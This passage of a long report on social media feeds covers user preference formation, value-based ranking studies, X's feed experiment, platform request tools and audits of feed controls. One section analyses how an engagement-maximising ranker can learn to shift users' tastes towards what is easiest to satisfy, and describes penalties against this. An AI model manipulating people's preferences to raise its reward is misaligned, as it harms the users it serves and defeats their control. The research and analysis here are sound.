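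The people who preferred their first feed often found the interview feed repetitive or too narrow. One had asked for Star Wars posts and got more of them from the first description than from the interview, because the later answers diluted the main request. Popowski and colleagues noticed that people would answer a question even when they had no strong view, and that the system could then give the answer too much weight. If people form some preferences on the spot, a ranker shouldn't treat every answer as a firm preference.

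### Holding a value and wanting to see it

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, let people rank their X feeds by values instead of topics. Their browser extension has sliders for 78 values, such as wisdom, humour and tolerance. A language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each value, and the extension ranks posts by the sum of these scores, weighted by the user's slider settings. Many of the 12 people the team interviewed had no particular values in mind for their feeds until they browsed the list. One came across "obedient", thought of videos about traditional wives, and decided that they were "not for me".

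The team then gave 257 people either the full list or a shorter one drawn from a single source. On a scale from −1 to 1, people given a shorter list that included "Equality" assigned it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.07 among people given the full list. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options could be more precise, and used "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. That is plausible, but the margins of error are wide, at about 0.25 either way. Whatever the reason, a platform would have concluded that its users cared a good deal about seeing equality in their feeds if it offered only the short list, but hardly at all if it offered the full one.

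*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter list, the same 19 basic values on which Epstein and colleagues compared X's feed with its users. Participants filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them in life, then used sliders to say what they wanted more or less of in their feeds. They tended to want to see the values they held, but the link was loose. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation was positive for 94% of them.

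Some of that looseness is surely noise, since each correlation rests on only 19 pairs of numbers. But there are good reasons for the two to differ. The woodworker may care deeply about her family's safety but not want to read about burglaries all evening. A modest person may find posts praising humility unbearable. Someone with little ambition may enjoy hearing about her friends' promotions. A platform therefore can't work out what a person wants in her feed just by asking what she believes in.

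Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also showed 250 people two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by their sliders and one by X, and asked them to pick out their own. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one were right 61.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet for the people with all 19 sliders, the two orders had almost nothing in common. Perhaps the users' wishes were indefinite, or the language model judged the values in posts differently from the users, or twenty posts were too few to judge by. Whatever the reason, a user can check whether a feed has followed a request for less gossip much more easily than whether it has followed a request for more caring and less ambition.

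### A ranker that gains by changing its users

An interviewer may influence a user's preferences for an hour, but a feed can do so every day. A ranker that maximises engagement over a long period may even get more of it by changing those preferences. Suppose the woodworker gives her feed 5 units of engagement a night when it shows her lessons. Feuds bring in only 3 a night at first, but after ten nights she develops a taste for them and gives 8. A ranker that maximises only tonight's engagement will keep showing lessons. Over thirty nights, though, lessons bring in 30 × 5 = 150 units and feuds bring in 10 × 3 + 20 × 8 = 190, so a ranker that maximises the thirty-night total will show feuds and change her taste. It can learn to do this by trial and error, without anyone intending it.

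*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a ranker changes users' tastes. Each user's taste and each post is represented as a direction, and engagement is high when the two point the same way. Users choose with some randomness, and their tastes drift towards whatever will be easier to satisfy, given the posts they expect to see. The researchers designed the simulation so that people with certain tastes choose more predictably, which lets a ranker get more engagement from them. A ranker trained to maximise long-term engagement moved users away from their original tastes and made their tastes cluster around one point. A ranker trained to maximise short-term engagement had a similar but much weaker effect.

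To discourage such shifts, a designer needs some idea of which ones are bad. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define a good shift. They pick two baselines that seem fairly safe and penalise departures from them. One is the taste the user started with. The other is what they call her natural preference, meaning the taste she would have developed if the feed had shown her random posts. The ranker then has to please three versions of her:

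Score = engagement by her present taste + engagement by her starting taste + engagement by her natural taste

The last two terms use the posts she actually picked, but value them as those other versions of her would. The table shows the totals when the researchers could observe the simulated users' tastes directly.

| Engagement judged by | Short-sighted ranker | Long-term ranker | Long-term ranker with penalty |
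|---|---|---|---|
| Present taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural taste | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term ranker gets the most engagement, but from posts that would have been worth nothing to users given their initial preferences. Adding the penalty keeps users much closer to both baselines and reduces engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, though few companies would agree.

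A real platform can't observe tastes, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from what users had seen and chosen. The penalised ranker still came out well ahead on these estimates, though they overstated the other ranker's sum as 8.91 instead of 6.33.

None of this shows that any real platform shifts its users' tastes. The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The baselines are also debatable. Random posts are hardly a natural feed, since most would come from whoever posts most, which on Instagram means companies. And if a beginner comes to love hand-cut joints because of the lessons in her feed, a penalty based on her starting taste would still apply.

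### What X's algorithm did to its users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment published in *Nature*, provides better evidence that feeds change real people. In 2023 X let users choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company. They paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

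| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of turning ranking on, in points | Effect of turning it off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
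| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning ranking on in this table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, turning ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. Party loyalty, dislike of the other party and satisfaction with life did not change detectably.

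The accounts people follow may explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. Conservative posts were about a fifth more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts would remain in their chronological feeds if they switched back. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that, after seven weeks of ranking, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher. This may also be why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes when they turned ranking off on Facebook and Instagram, where the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed for years.

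The immediate effects are well established, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. The claim that these effects last is an inference, because nobody turned the algorithm on for a group of users, turned it off again and checked on them later. Instead, the study compares people who had been using the ranked feed with people who had deliberately chosen the chronological one. The second group was older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

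It is also unclear how far this was a shift in what people wanted from their feeds. Following an account expresses a wish about a feed, unlike an opinion about Ukraine. But if the woodworker follows a joiner she had never heard of, she may only have found something that suits the taste she already had. Some of the people who followed conservative activists may have made a similar discovery, and others may have come to want something new. Either way, the accounts a person follows aren't independent evidence of what she wanted before the algorithm began choosing posts for her, even though a chronological feed uses them as if they were.

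### Preferences about preferences

People may be glad that a feed has changed their taste. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin make this objection to Carroll and colleagues in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, much like the second-order desires in Frankfurt's hierarchy. One of the two men dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender gradually taught him to enjoy them, a penalty based on his starting taste would count against it, even though he wants that change.

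People can also care about how their tastes change. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste by trying recipes, but object if an app had instilled it without telling him. Ashton and Franklin therefore propose that a recommender should predict how its suggestions will change a user and ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would be hard to do post by post, because five hundred posts about feuds might change a user when one would not. It would be easier to ask about a trend, for instance by telling a user that feuds have grown from a tenth of her viewing to a third since March and asking whether she wants that to continue.

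But the same doubt applies to her meta-preferences, the preferences she has about her own preferences. After a year of feuds, she may say she is glad to have become someone who follows them, and the feuds may have produced that attitude too. Ashton and Franklin accept that there can be any number of levels. They also concede that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval. They reply that meta-preferences are more stable. A new burger bar may change what a person wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a serious illness might change even that. The X experiment is consistent with the general idea that some attitudes are harder to change than others, since seven weeks of ranking shifted opinions on policy but not party loyalty. But nobody has tested whether meta-preferences stay stable while people's feeds change,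 and people can use a feed for years.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this difficulty mathematically. In its model, the same event can have different values under a person's earlier and later preferences, so someone has to decide which preferences to use. The paper compares eight ways of deciding and finds that each either can allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. For example, a ranker that has to satisfy the user's original tastes can't help her learn to like new things. If it has to satisfy her final tastes instead, it is rewarded for shifting them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy.

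Meta-preferences therefore extend the regress in principle, but asking about them is still worthwhile because the answers distinguish the man who wants to like mushrooms from the woman who is dismayed by her new interest in feuds. No record of behaviour could do that. A rule about the platform's conduct can stop the regress. The platform should tell people when their viewing is changing, let them refuse the change, and make it easy to undo. Like a ban on misleading advertisements, this rule doesn't depend on finding a highest preference that nothing has influenced. It leaves open whether the woman's new taste is good for her, but she can at least consider that question herself.

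### Asking again

If people form many of their wishes while answering questions about them, their requests are weaker evidence of what they wanted beforehand. This is no reason to prefer a ranker that learns from clicks, because the feed has influenced those too, and nobody asked users whether they wanted that. It also only slightly weakens the argument that users are entitled to direct their own attention, because they are still entitled to make a choice even if they form the preference behind it only when asked.

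Who writes the suggestions matters more if people form their preferences while choosing. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's point that if a patient forms her preference while a doctor explains the treatment options, the doctor is helping to create it, and has to do so consciously and without dominating her. Most doctors have little to gain from what a patient decides, compared with a company that earns money from longer visits and so has a reason to suggest topics that will keep users watching. Suggestions help people say what they want, so leaving them out would be a mistake, but a platform could vary them at random and publish how much users' answers change.

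Unsettled wishes are a good reason to make requests easy to revise. Popowski and colleagues recommend treating suggestions as provisional and letting people mark an answer as tentative, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues want users to be able to return to their settings as their lives change. A ranker could follow firm answers more closely than uncertain ones. The platform could tell them apart by asking in two different ways. If the woodworker prefers lessons when asked to choose, and gives them most of the hour when asked to divide it, the platform can act on that with some confidence. If her two answers conflict, it can show her both and make only a small change in the meantime.

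Asking repeatedly, as Compass does with its prompts, could lead a user to agree in small steps to something she would have refused at the start. If the feed is changing what she wants, each new answer may simply approve the latest change. A platform can guard against this by showing her earlier answers beside each new question, so that she can decide whether to renew or drop what she asked for before. Until she answers, the old request should stay in force. Otherwise the platform could get rid of any request it disliked by asking about it so often that she stopped replying.

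## What happens when users are given controls

For years, users who wanted less celebrity gossip had to press a button on one gossip post after another and hope the system inferred what they wanted. In the year to December 2026, most large platforms began accepting requests about a whole feed, often in plain language. The woodworker can now type "less celebrity gossip" into several apps. Whether she sees less of it depends on how long each app keeps her request and how much weight it gives the request compared with what she continues to click.

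### What a user can ask for

Instagram's Your Algorithm, the list of inferred topics that Mosseri has promoted, covered only short videos at first. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), it reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Users can type in topics they want to see more or less of, and a change made in one place applies in all three. Posts that appear because of a topic on the list carry a label such as "From Running", so users can see some of the effect of asking for more of a topic, but they get no label when Instagram leaves a post out.

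Facebook introduced a feature of the same name in October 2026. Users can make requests in their own words, and if they tap "Not interested" on a post, the app may ask what they disliked about it. Meta says that recommendations change within the same session, and that its ranking combines what people write with what it has inferred from their likes, comments and viewing. It doesn't say how much weight each gets. Neither Instagram nor Facebook gives an expiry date for requests.

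On Threads, by contrast, a user makes a request in a public post that begins "Dear Algo". Her feed then changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Anyone who reposts her request gets the same change. Social Media Today notes that she can also cancel the request early. Meta's examples are a live basketball game and a series that someone hasn't caught up on yet, and three days may suit those. The woodworker's wish is lasting, so she would have to post it to her followers again every three days.

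Connor Hayes, who runs Threads, has said that the three-day limit may change. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, he also says that if a user engages with many of the requested posts, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. A request for more of something can therefore become permanent through the user's behaviour, but a request for less cannot become permanent this way, because users can't engage with posts they aren't shown.

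On YouTube, a request creates a separate feed beside the usual one. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, reports that since October signed-in viewers in the United States can describe a feed in English, such as "guided meditations under 10 minutes", and keep up to three such feeds, or eight if they pay for Premium. A prompt expires after 30 days without use. The feature disappears for anyone who has turned off their watch history, so a viewer can't request a feed without letting YouTube record what she watches. In its August guidance, YouTube says that videos watched in a custom feed join the viewer's ordinary history and may influence her main Home feed.

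X also adds separate feeds. At the April launch, paying subscribers with iPhones could pin any of more than 75 set topics as tabs, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). X introduced a tool for snoozing topics in the "For You" feed at the same time. Nikita Bier, then head of product, said that the timelines use the algorithm's personalisation and work "even better when it's a topic you already engage with" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained* (2026)). If so, they help least when a user asks for something new, because her past behaviour is then the least reliable guide to what she wants.

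Bluesky's Attie gives users the most freedom but reaches the fewest people. A user describes a feed in conversation, and a coding agent built with Anthropic's Claude writes the software for it (Tech Times' *Bluesky Introduces Agentic AI 'Attie' That Delivers Custom Feeds Based on Preferences*, 2026). Attie is a separate app from Bluesky and opened in March as an invitation-only test (Geo News' *What is Bluesky Attie?*). In October, Mitchell still called it experimental (*Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*, 2026).

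| Control | What it accepts | How long a request lasts | What behaviour still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | No stated limit | Supplies the inferred topics on the list |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Topics, and free text about any post | No stated limit | Enters the ranking together with the request |
| Threads, Dear Algo | A public post asking for more or less of something | Three days | Can make a request for more permanent |
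| YouTube, custom feeds | A description of a separate feed | Until 30 days pass without use | Continues to shape Home, which also learns from the custom feed |
| X, Custom Timelines | One of 75 or more set topics, as a separate tab | No stated limit | Personalises every timeline |
| Bluesky, Attie | A description of a separate feed | No stated limit | Depends on the feed the user describes |

A separate feed can show the woodworker joinery without ranking it against posts about feuds, but her request applies only while she is in that feed. When she opens YouTube at half past midnight, she can still land on Home, where the ranker has been learning from her behavior all along. A request that changes the main feed still applies when she has forgotten about it, but there it is weighed against predictions of what she will click. She may need both kinds of control. Meta's *User Control* also lists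 a friends-only feed on Facebook, which could show her the friend's news she forgot to ask for.

### How a request becomes a ranking

To follow a user's request, a platform has to score how well each post matches it. A large language model can rate a post against a request such as "less celebrity gossip", but rating a billion posts for every request would take far too long. In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) developed a faster method and tried it on films. They had language models invent requests and rate how well various films matched them, which gave 220,000 examples. They then trained smaller models to imitate the ratings. One model turns a request into a list of numbers, another turns a film into a list of the same length, and multiplying the lists together gives the estimated match.

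The system can prepare the films' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model and some arithmetic. This is little enough computation that the system can be used to pick candidates as well as rank them. The choice of candidates matters because only a few hundred posts reach the ranking stage, and if none of them is about woodworking, the ranking can't put a woodworking lesson first.

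*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has tested on live traffic. The system keeps a written profile of what each user has said she likes and dislikes. When she adds a new interest, it searches for suitable posts in the background and adds some to the candidates the ordinary system picked. A small language model then scores all the candidates against her profile in one pass, which takes about a third of a second.

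Each system finally has to combine the match with predicted engagement. If α is the request weight, the blend is:

Score = α × match to request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

For the three-post example, the first row below shows predicted engagement alone and the last shows the match alone.

| Request weight (α) | A: celebrity feud | B: woodworking lesson | C: friend's news | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
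| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A-C-B |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.54 | A-C-B |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | A-B-C |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.48 | B-A-C |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.42 | B-C-A |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | B-C-A |

At α = 0.2, the woodworker's request changes nothing, although the platform can truthfully tell her that it took the request into account. The lesson passes her friend's news when α reaches about 0.22 and takes first place when α passes 1/3. The feud stays above the friend's news until α passes 0.5. Between about 0.22 and 0.5, the lesson rises partly by displacing her friend's news, while the gossip she complained about remains in first or second place.

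Her behaviour can also undo a request that worked at first. Suppose α is 0.35, so the lesson ranks first with 0.61 against 0.585 for the feud. She then skips a few lessons one week because she is tired, and the ranker lowers its prediction for them from 0.4 to 0.2. The lesson's score falls to 0.48, below the 0.495 for her friend's news, and the order is A-C-B again. Her request and α haven't changed, and she would have no way of knowing that skipping lessons had moved the lesson back to last place.

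How the system interprets "less" matters as much as the weight. The table gives the feud a match of 0, the same as any other subject the woodworker didn't ask for. Shape Your Feed gives negative scores to posts on topics a user dislikes. If the feud scored −1 instead of 0, the woodworker would get the order she asked for, B-C-A, once α passed 0.22 instead of 0.5. Shape Your Feed also drops every post whose match falls below a set threshold before it blends the scores. This excludes those posts however tempting they are and whatever the value of α, but it can remove gossip entirely when the user only asked for less.

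Carroll and colleagues got better results by ranking the films on each measure and blending their positions than by blending the raw scores, probably because the two sets of scores were spread very differently. With blended positions, the woodworker's three posts would stay in the order A-C-B until α reached 0.5, then switch directly to B-C-A. The change would be more gradual on a long list, but a slider marked "how much to follow my request" could still have no effect over much of its range.

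Xu and colleagues don't disclose α or the threshold. CTRL-Rec suggests that a platform could let users choose the weight. This would at least make the trade-off visible, though few people would know what a weight of 0.35 means without seeing its effect on their own feed.

### What happened in the tests

Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films with ordinary genre and decade filters, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for typed requests. On a seven-point scale, users rated the version with the box higher for control (5.4 against 4.4) and satisfaction with the recommendations (5.7 against 4.9), and found it much easier to express what they wanted (6.2 against 3.2). The share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5% with the box.

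The 19 participants marked 16% of the films as interesting when they could type requests and 14% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests didn't reduce engagement, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate fall. People looking for a film also have a purpose, unlike many who open a feed. The study gave requests a weight of 0.995, which is more than any platform is likely to start with on either reading of the paper. The wording suggests that this number is a share of the total, in which case engagement had almost no effect on the ranking. The formula suggests that the system multiplied the match by 0.995 and then added it to the engagement score, in which case engagement counted for about half.

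Meta's live test was much larger but produced much smaller effects. It ran for several months on a random selection of adult users in the United States and Canada. When people gave feedback on a post, the test group saw buttons with reasons that a language model had written for that post, while the comparison group saw fixed reasons such as "spam". Meta didn't include typed requests in the test, so that differences in the interface wouldn't affect the results. Meta also tested the new buttons without the system that re-ranks the feed and finds new posts.

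| Change from the usual feed | New buttons only | New buttons and re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Taps on the controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (could be chance) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (could be chance) | −2.74% |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% (could be chance) | +0.16% |

These are relative changes, so if users had been dismissing 1,000 posts, they would now dismiss 983. The drop probably means that they saw slightly fewer posts they wanted to reject. They tapped the controls slightly more than before, so they probably hadn't given up on complaining. But Xu and colleagues describe this as better "user sentiment" without asking anyone how they felt, and they don't report results separately for people who used the buttons. If most people in the test never pressed one, the effect on those who did could be much larger than 2%.

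Better-worded buttons alone got people to say more about what they disliked, but made no measurable difference to what they disliked until the ranking changed too. Xu and colleagues also checked whether Meta's older models, which predict taps on "show more" and "show less", reflected users' stated wishes. The models gave almost the same "show less" predictions to posts that matched people's expressed preferences as to posts that didn't, so a company can collect requests for years without ranking posts according to them.

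Language models also make mistakes when matching posts to requests. Meta's model agreed with human labels on 95.8% of 1,029 examples, but that figure overstates how well it identifies matches, because most posts have nothing to do with what a user has asked for. The model found about three quarters of the posts that did match, and about a quarter of the posts it marked as matches did not. A user who sees gossip after asking for less can't tell whether the system misclassified the post or gave her request too little weight.

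### Compass

Both of these systems wait for the user to say what she wants, whereas Compass, the browser extension for YouTube's short videos, prompts her while she scrolls. If she watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass may suggest a preference to avoid video games. When it can't determine whether a clip counts as one of the "scientific fun facts" she asked for, it asks her. It also periodically summarises what she has been watching and what each of her preferences has changed.

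Compass then enforces her preferences without YouTube's help. It removes videos she wants to avoid before she sees them. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something she wants more of, it opens a background tab, searches for such videos, and watches and likes them on her behalf. It has to simulate her behaviour this way for her stated preferences to affect her YouTube recommendations. If the feed still doesn't change, Compass inserts matching videos directly.

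Barua and colleagues tested Compass on 15 people, mostly young adults, over ten days. Eight used Compass itself. The other seven used a version in which they could write the same kinds of preference on a separate page. This version filtered out unwanted videos, but it steered the feed only once, when a person created a preference. To steer it again, they had to press a button.

| Result | Compass | Version without prompts |
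|---|---|---|
| Times each person refined a preference | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what people wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Background steering runs per person | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The seven people in the comparison group made only one refinement between them, an average of 0.14. They had written about as many preferences as the Compass group, so they did have wishes about their feeds. One of them forgot that the system existed. People using Compass made 92 refinements, 73 of them in the feed itself.

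The first row of the table is good evidence for prompts. The next two rows are much weaker evidence, because Compass also steered the feed automatically, while the comparison group had to remember to steer it themselves. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the gain in wanted videos to this automatic steering. Testing prompts and automatic steering separately would show how much each contributes. Compass brought no significant improvement on videos people wanted to avoid, probably because both Compass and the comparison version filtered those out.

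People using Compass felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with so few people those differences could be due to chance. They turned down fewer prompts as the sessions went on. Barua and colleagues read this as a sign that the suggestions had become more accurate, but people might also have got used to agreeing.

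The study has other limits. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections, paid them $80 and asked them for up to five half-hour sessions on a computer, so the study can't show how people would use the prompts on their phones over a year. Participants also mostly asked for subjects, such as the history of the Beatles, and rarely for changes to the pace of the feed or how compulsively they watched it. Such requests may be sincere, but they don't take much reflection. The prompts appear beside particular videos, which seems to make people think more about the video in front of them than about how they want to spend their evening.

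### Buttons that do little

Compass steers YouTube from outside partly because earlier research had found YouTube's own controls weak. The best-known audit is *Does This Button Work?* (2022) by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla gave volunteers an extension that added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers, pressing it sent YouTube the signal for "Not interested" or another of its controls, while for a comparison group it sent nothing. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

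Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts and got a very different result. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of that topic. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of videos on the topic from the home page on average. These accounts had short histories, and their behaviour matched their requests. Mozilla's volunteers were real viewers, who presumably kept watching some of the things they had rejected. Both results would make sense if the button works well when users' behaviour agrees with it and poorly when it doesn't. In that case, it works poorly for people trying to change what they watch, who need it most.

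Both audits predate the new request tools, and nobody has yet published a comparable audit of those tools. One would be fairly easy to run. Volunteers would make the same request on each platform, half of them would keep clicking on what they had asked to see less of, and researchers would count the unwanted posts a month later.

Users may find it hard to do this checking themselves. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues gave people feeds with control settings, some of which worked while others responded at random. People were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results weren't what they expected, they often blamed themselves. This supports the worry that a control can make people feel heard without changing anything.

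A later experiment makes the danger look smaller. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 people browse a Twitter feed with a working control, a fake one or none. The fake control still improved satisfaction, but by much less than in the original study. The later result deserves more weight because its sample was larger. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how people respond to a fake control after using it for months, though their goodwill seems unlikely to last. In Meta's test, however, people who got only the new buttons kept pressing them, at a slightly higher rate than people with the old ones.

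### Why few people use controls

Researchers and companies agree that few people use feed controls. Carroll and colleagues cite a review of industry practice that says so, Barua and colleagues say that only a small fraction of people build a custom feed where a platform allows it, and Xu and colleagues expect most passive users to stay with the ordinary ranking. None of them gives a rate. A Social Media Today columnist, who also gives no figures, suggests that people just want to know that controls exist and are then happy to let the algorithm choose.

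Some people surely feel that way. Someone who opens TikTok for ten minutes on a train may have no wish worth typing, and a default that predicts her clicks may suit her well. But many people who don't use a control don't know it exists, so their behaviour doesn't show that they are indifferent to it. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know about the "Not interested" button, although it had been there for years.

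Effort explains some of the rest. The comparison group in the Compass study knew about the controls and had used them, but almost never returned to them once doing so meant leaving the feed. When the same kind of choice appeared on the screen, people made it repeatedly. Participants' initial willingness to write preferences is weaker evidence of interest, because the researchers had shown them how and were paying them.

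Controls with more options can take less effort to use. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) had ten people compare three sets of controls for a Bluesky feed. The simplest had only buttons on posts. The next added filters and typed requests, and the fullest also had adjustable weights, a history of changes and an explanation of why each post had appeared. Several people found a simpler set more demanding than a richer one. With buttons alone, participants couldn't say why they disliked a post, and seven participants saw the system infer the wrong reason. If the woodworker rejects a clip because the presenter shouts and then stops seeing lessons, she has to notice the mistake, work out its cause and press more buttons to repair it, which takes longer than typing "less shouting" would have.

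Goyal and colleagues also describe a later problem, which they call preference debt. A user's quick reactions pile up as stored rules until their combined effect no longer matches what she wants. She then has to go through the rules and clear them out, which can take an hour even if each reaction took a second.

Distrust is harder to measure, because a user who has stopped trusting a button leaves the same record as one who never cared about it. Participants in *Pilot* trusted a set of controls when they could see what it had done and correct it, and cared less about how many preferences they could express. Compass users also pressed like and dislike significantly more often than the comparison group. Barua and colleagues think this was because the extension immediately responded with a suggested preference, while YouTube alone would have shown no response. If people press a button more when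 they can see it work, some of those who ignore it today probably think it doesn't work.

A platform could distinguish between these explanations by telling one randomly chosen group about a control, putting it directly in the feed for another, and showing a third what their last request had changed. If use rose only in the third group, that would suggest distrust. If use stayed low in all three, indifference would be the best explanation, at least for the requests the platform allows.

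The number of requests is a poor measure of a control's success. A good control may need only one request a year from someone whose tastes are stable. Threads will count a new request every three days from a user who wants the same thing all year. People will also press a button repeatedly if it fails, like the Facebook user who asked for "less of this" more than 100 times. More informative measures would be how many people have a request in force and how much they still see of what they asked to avoid.
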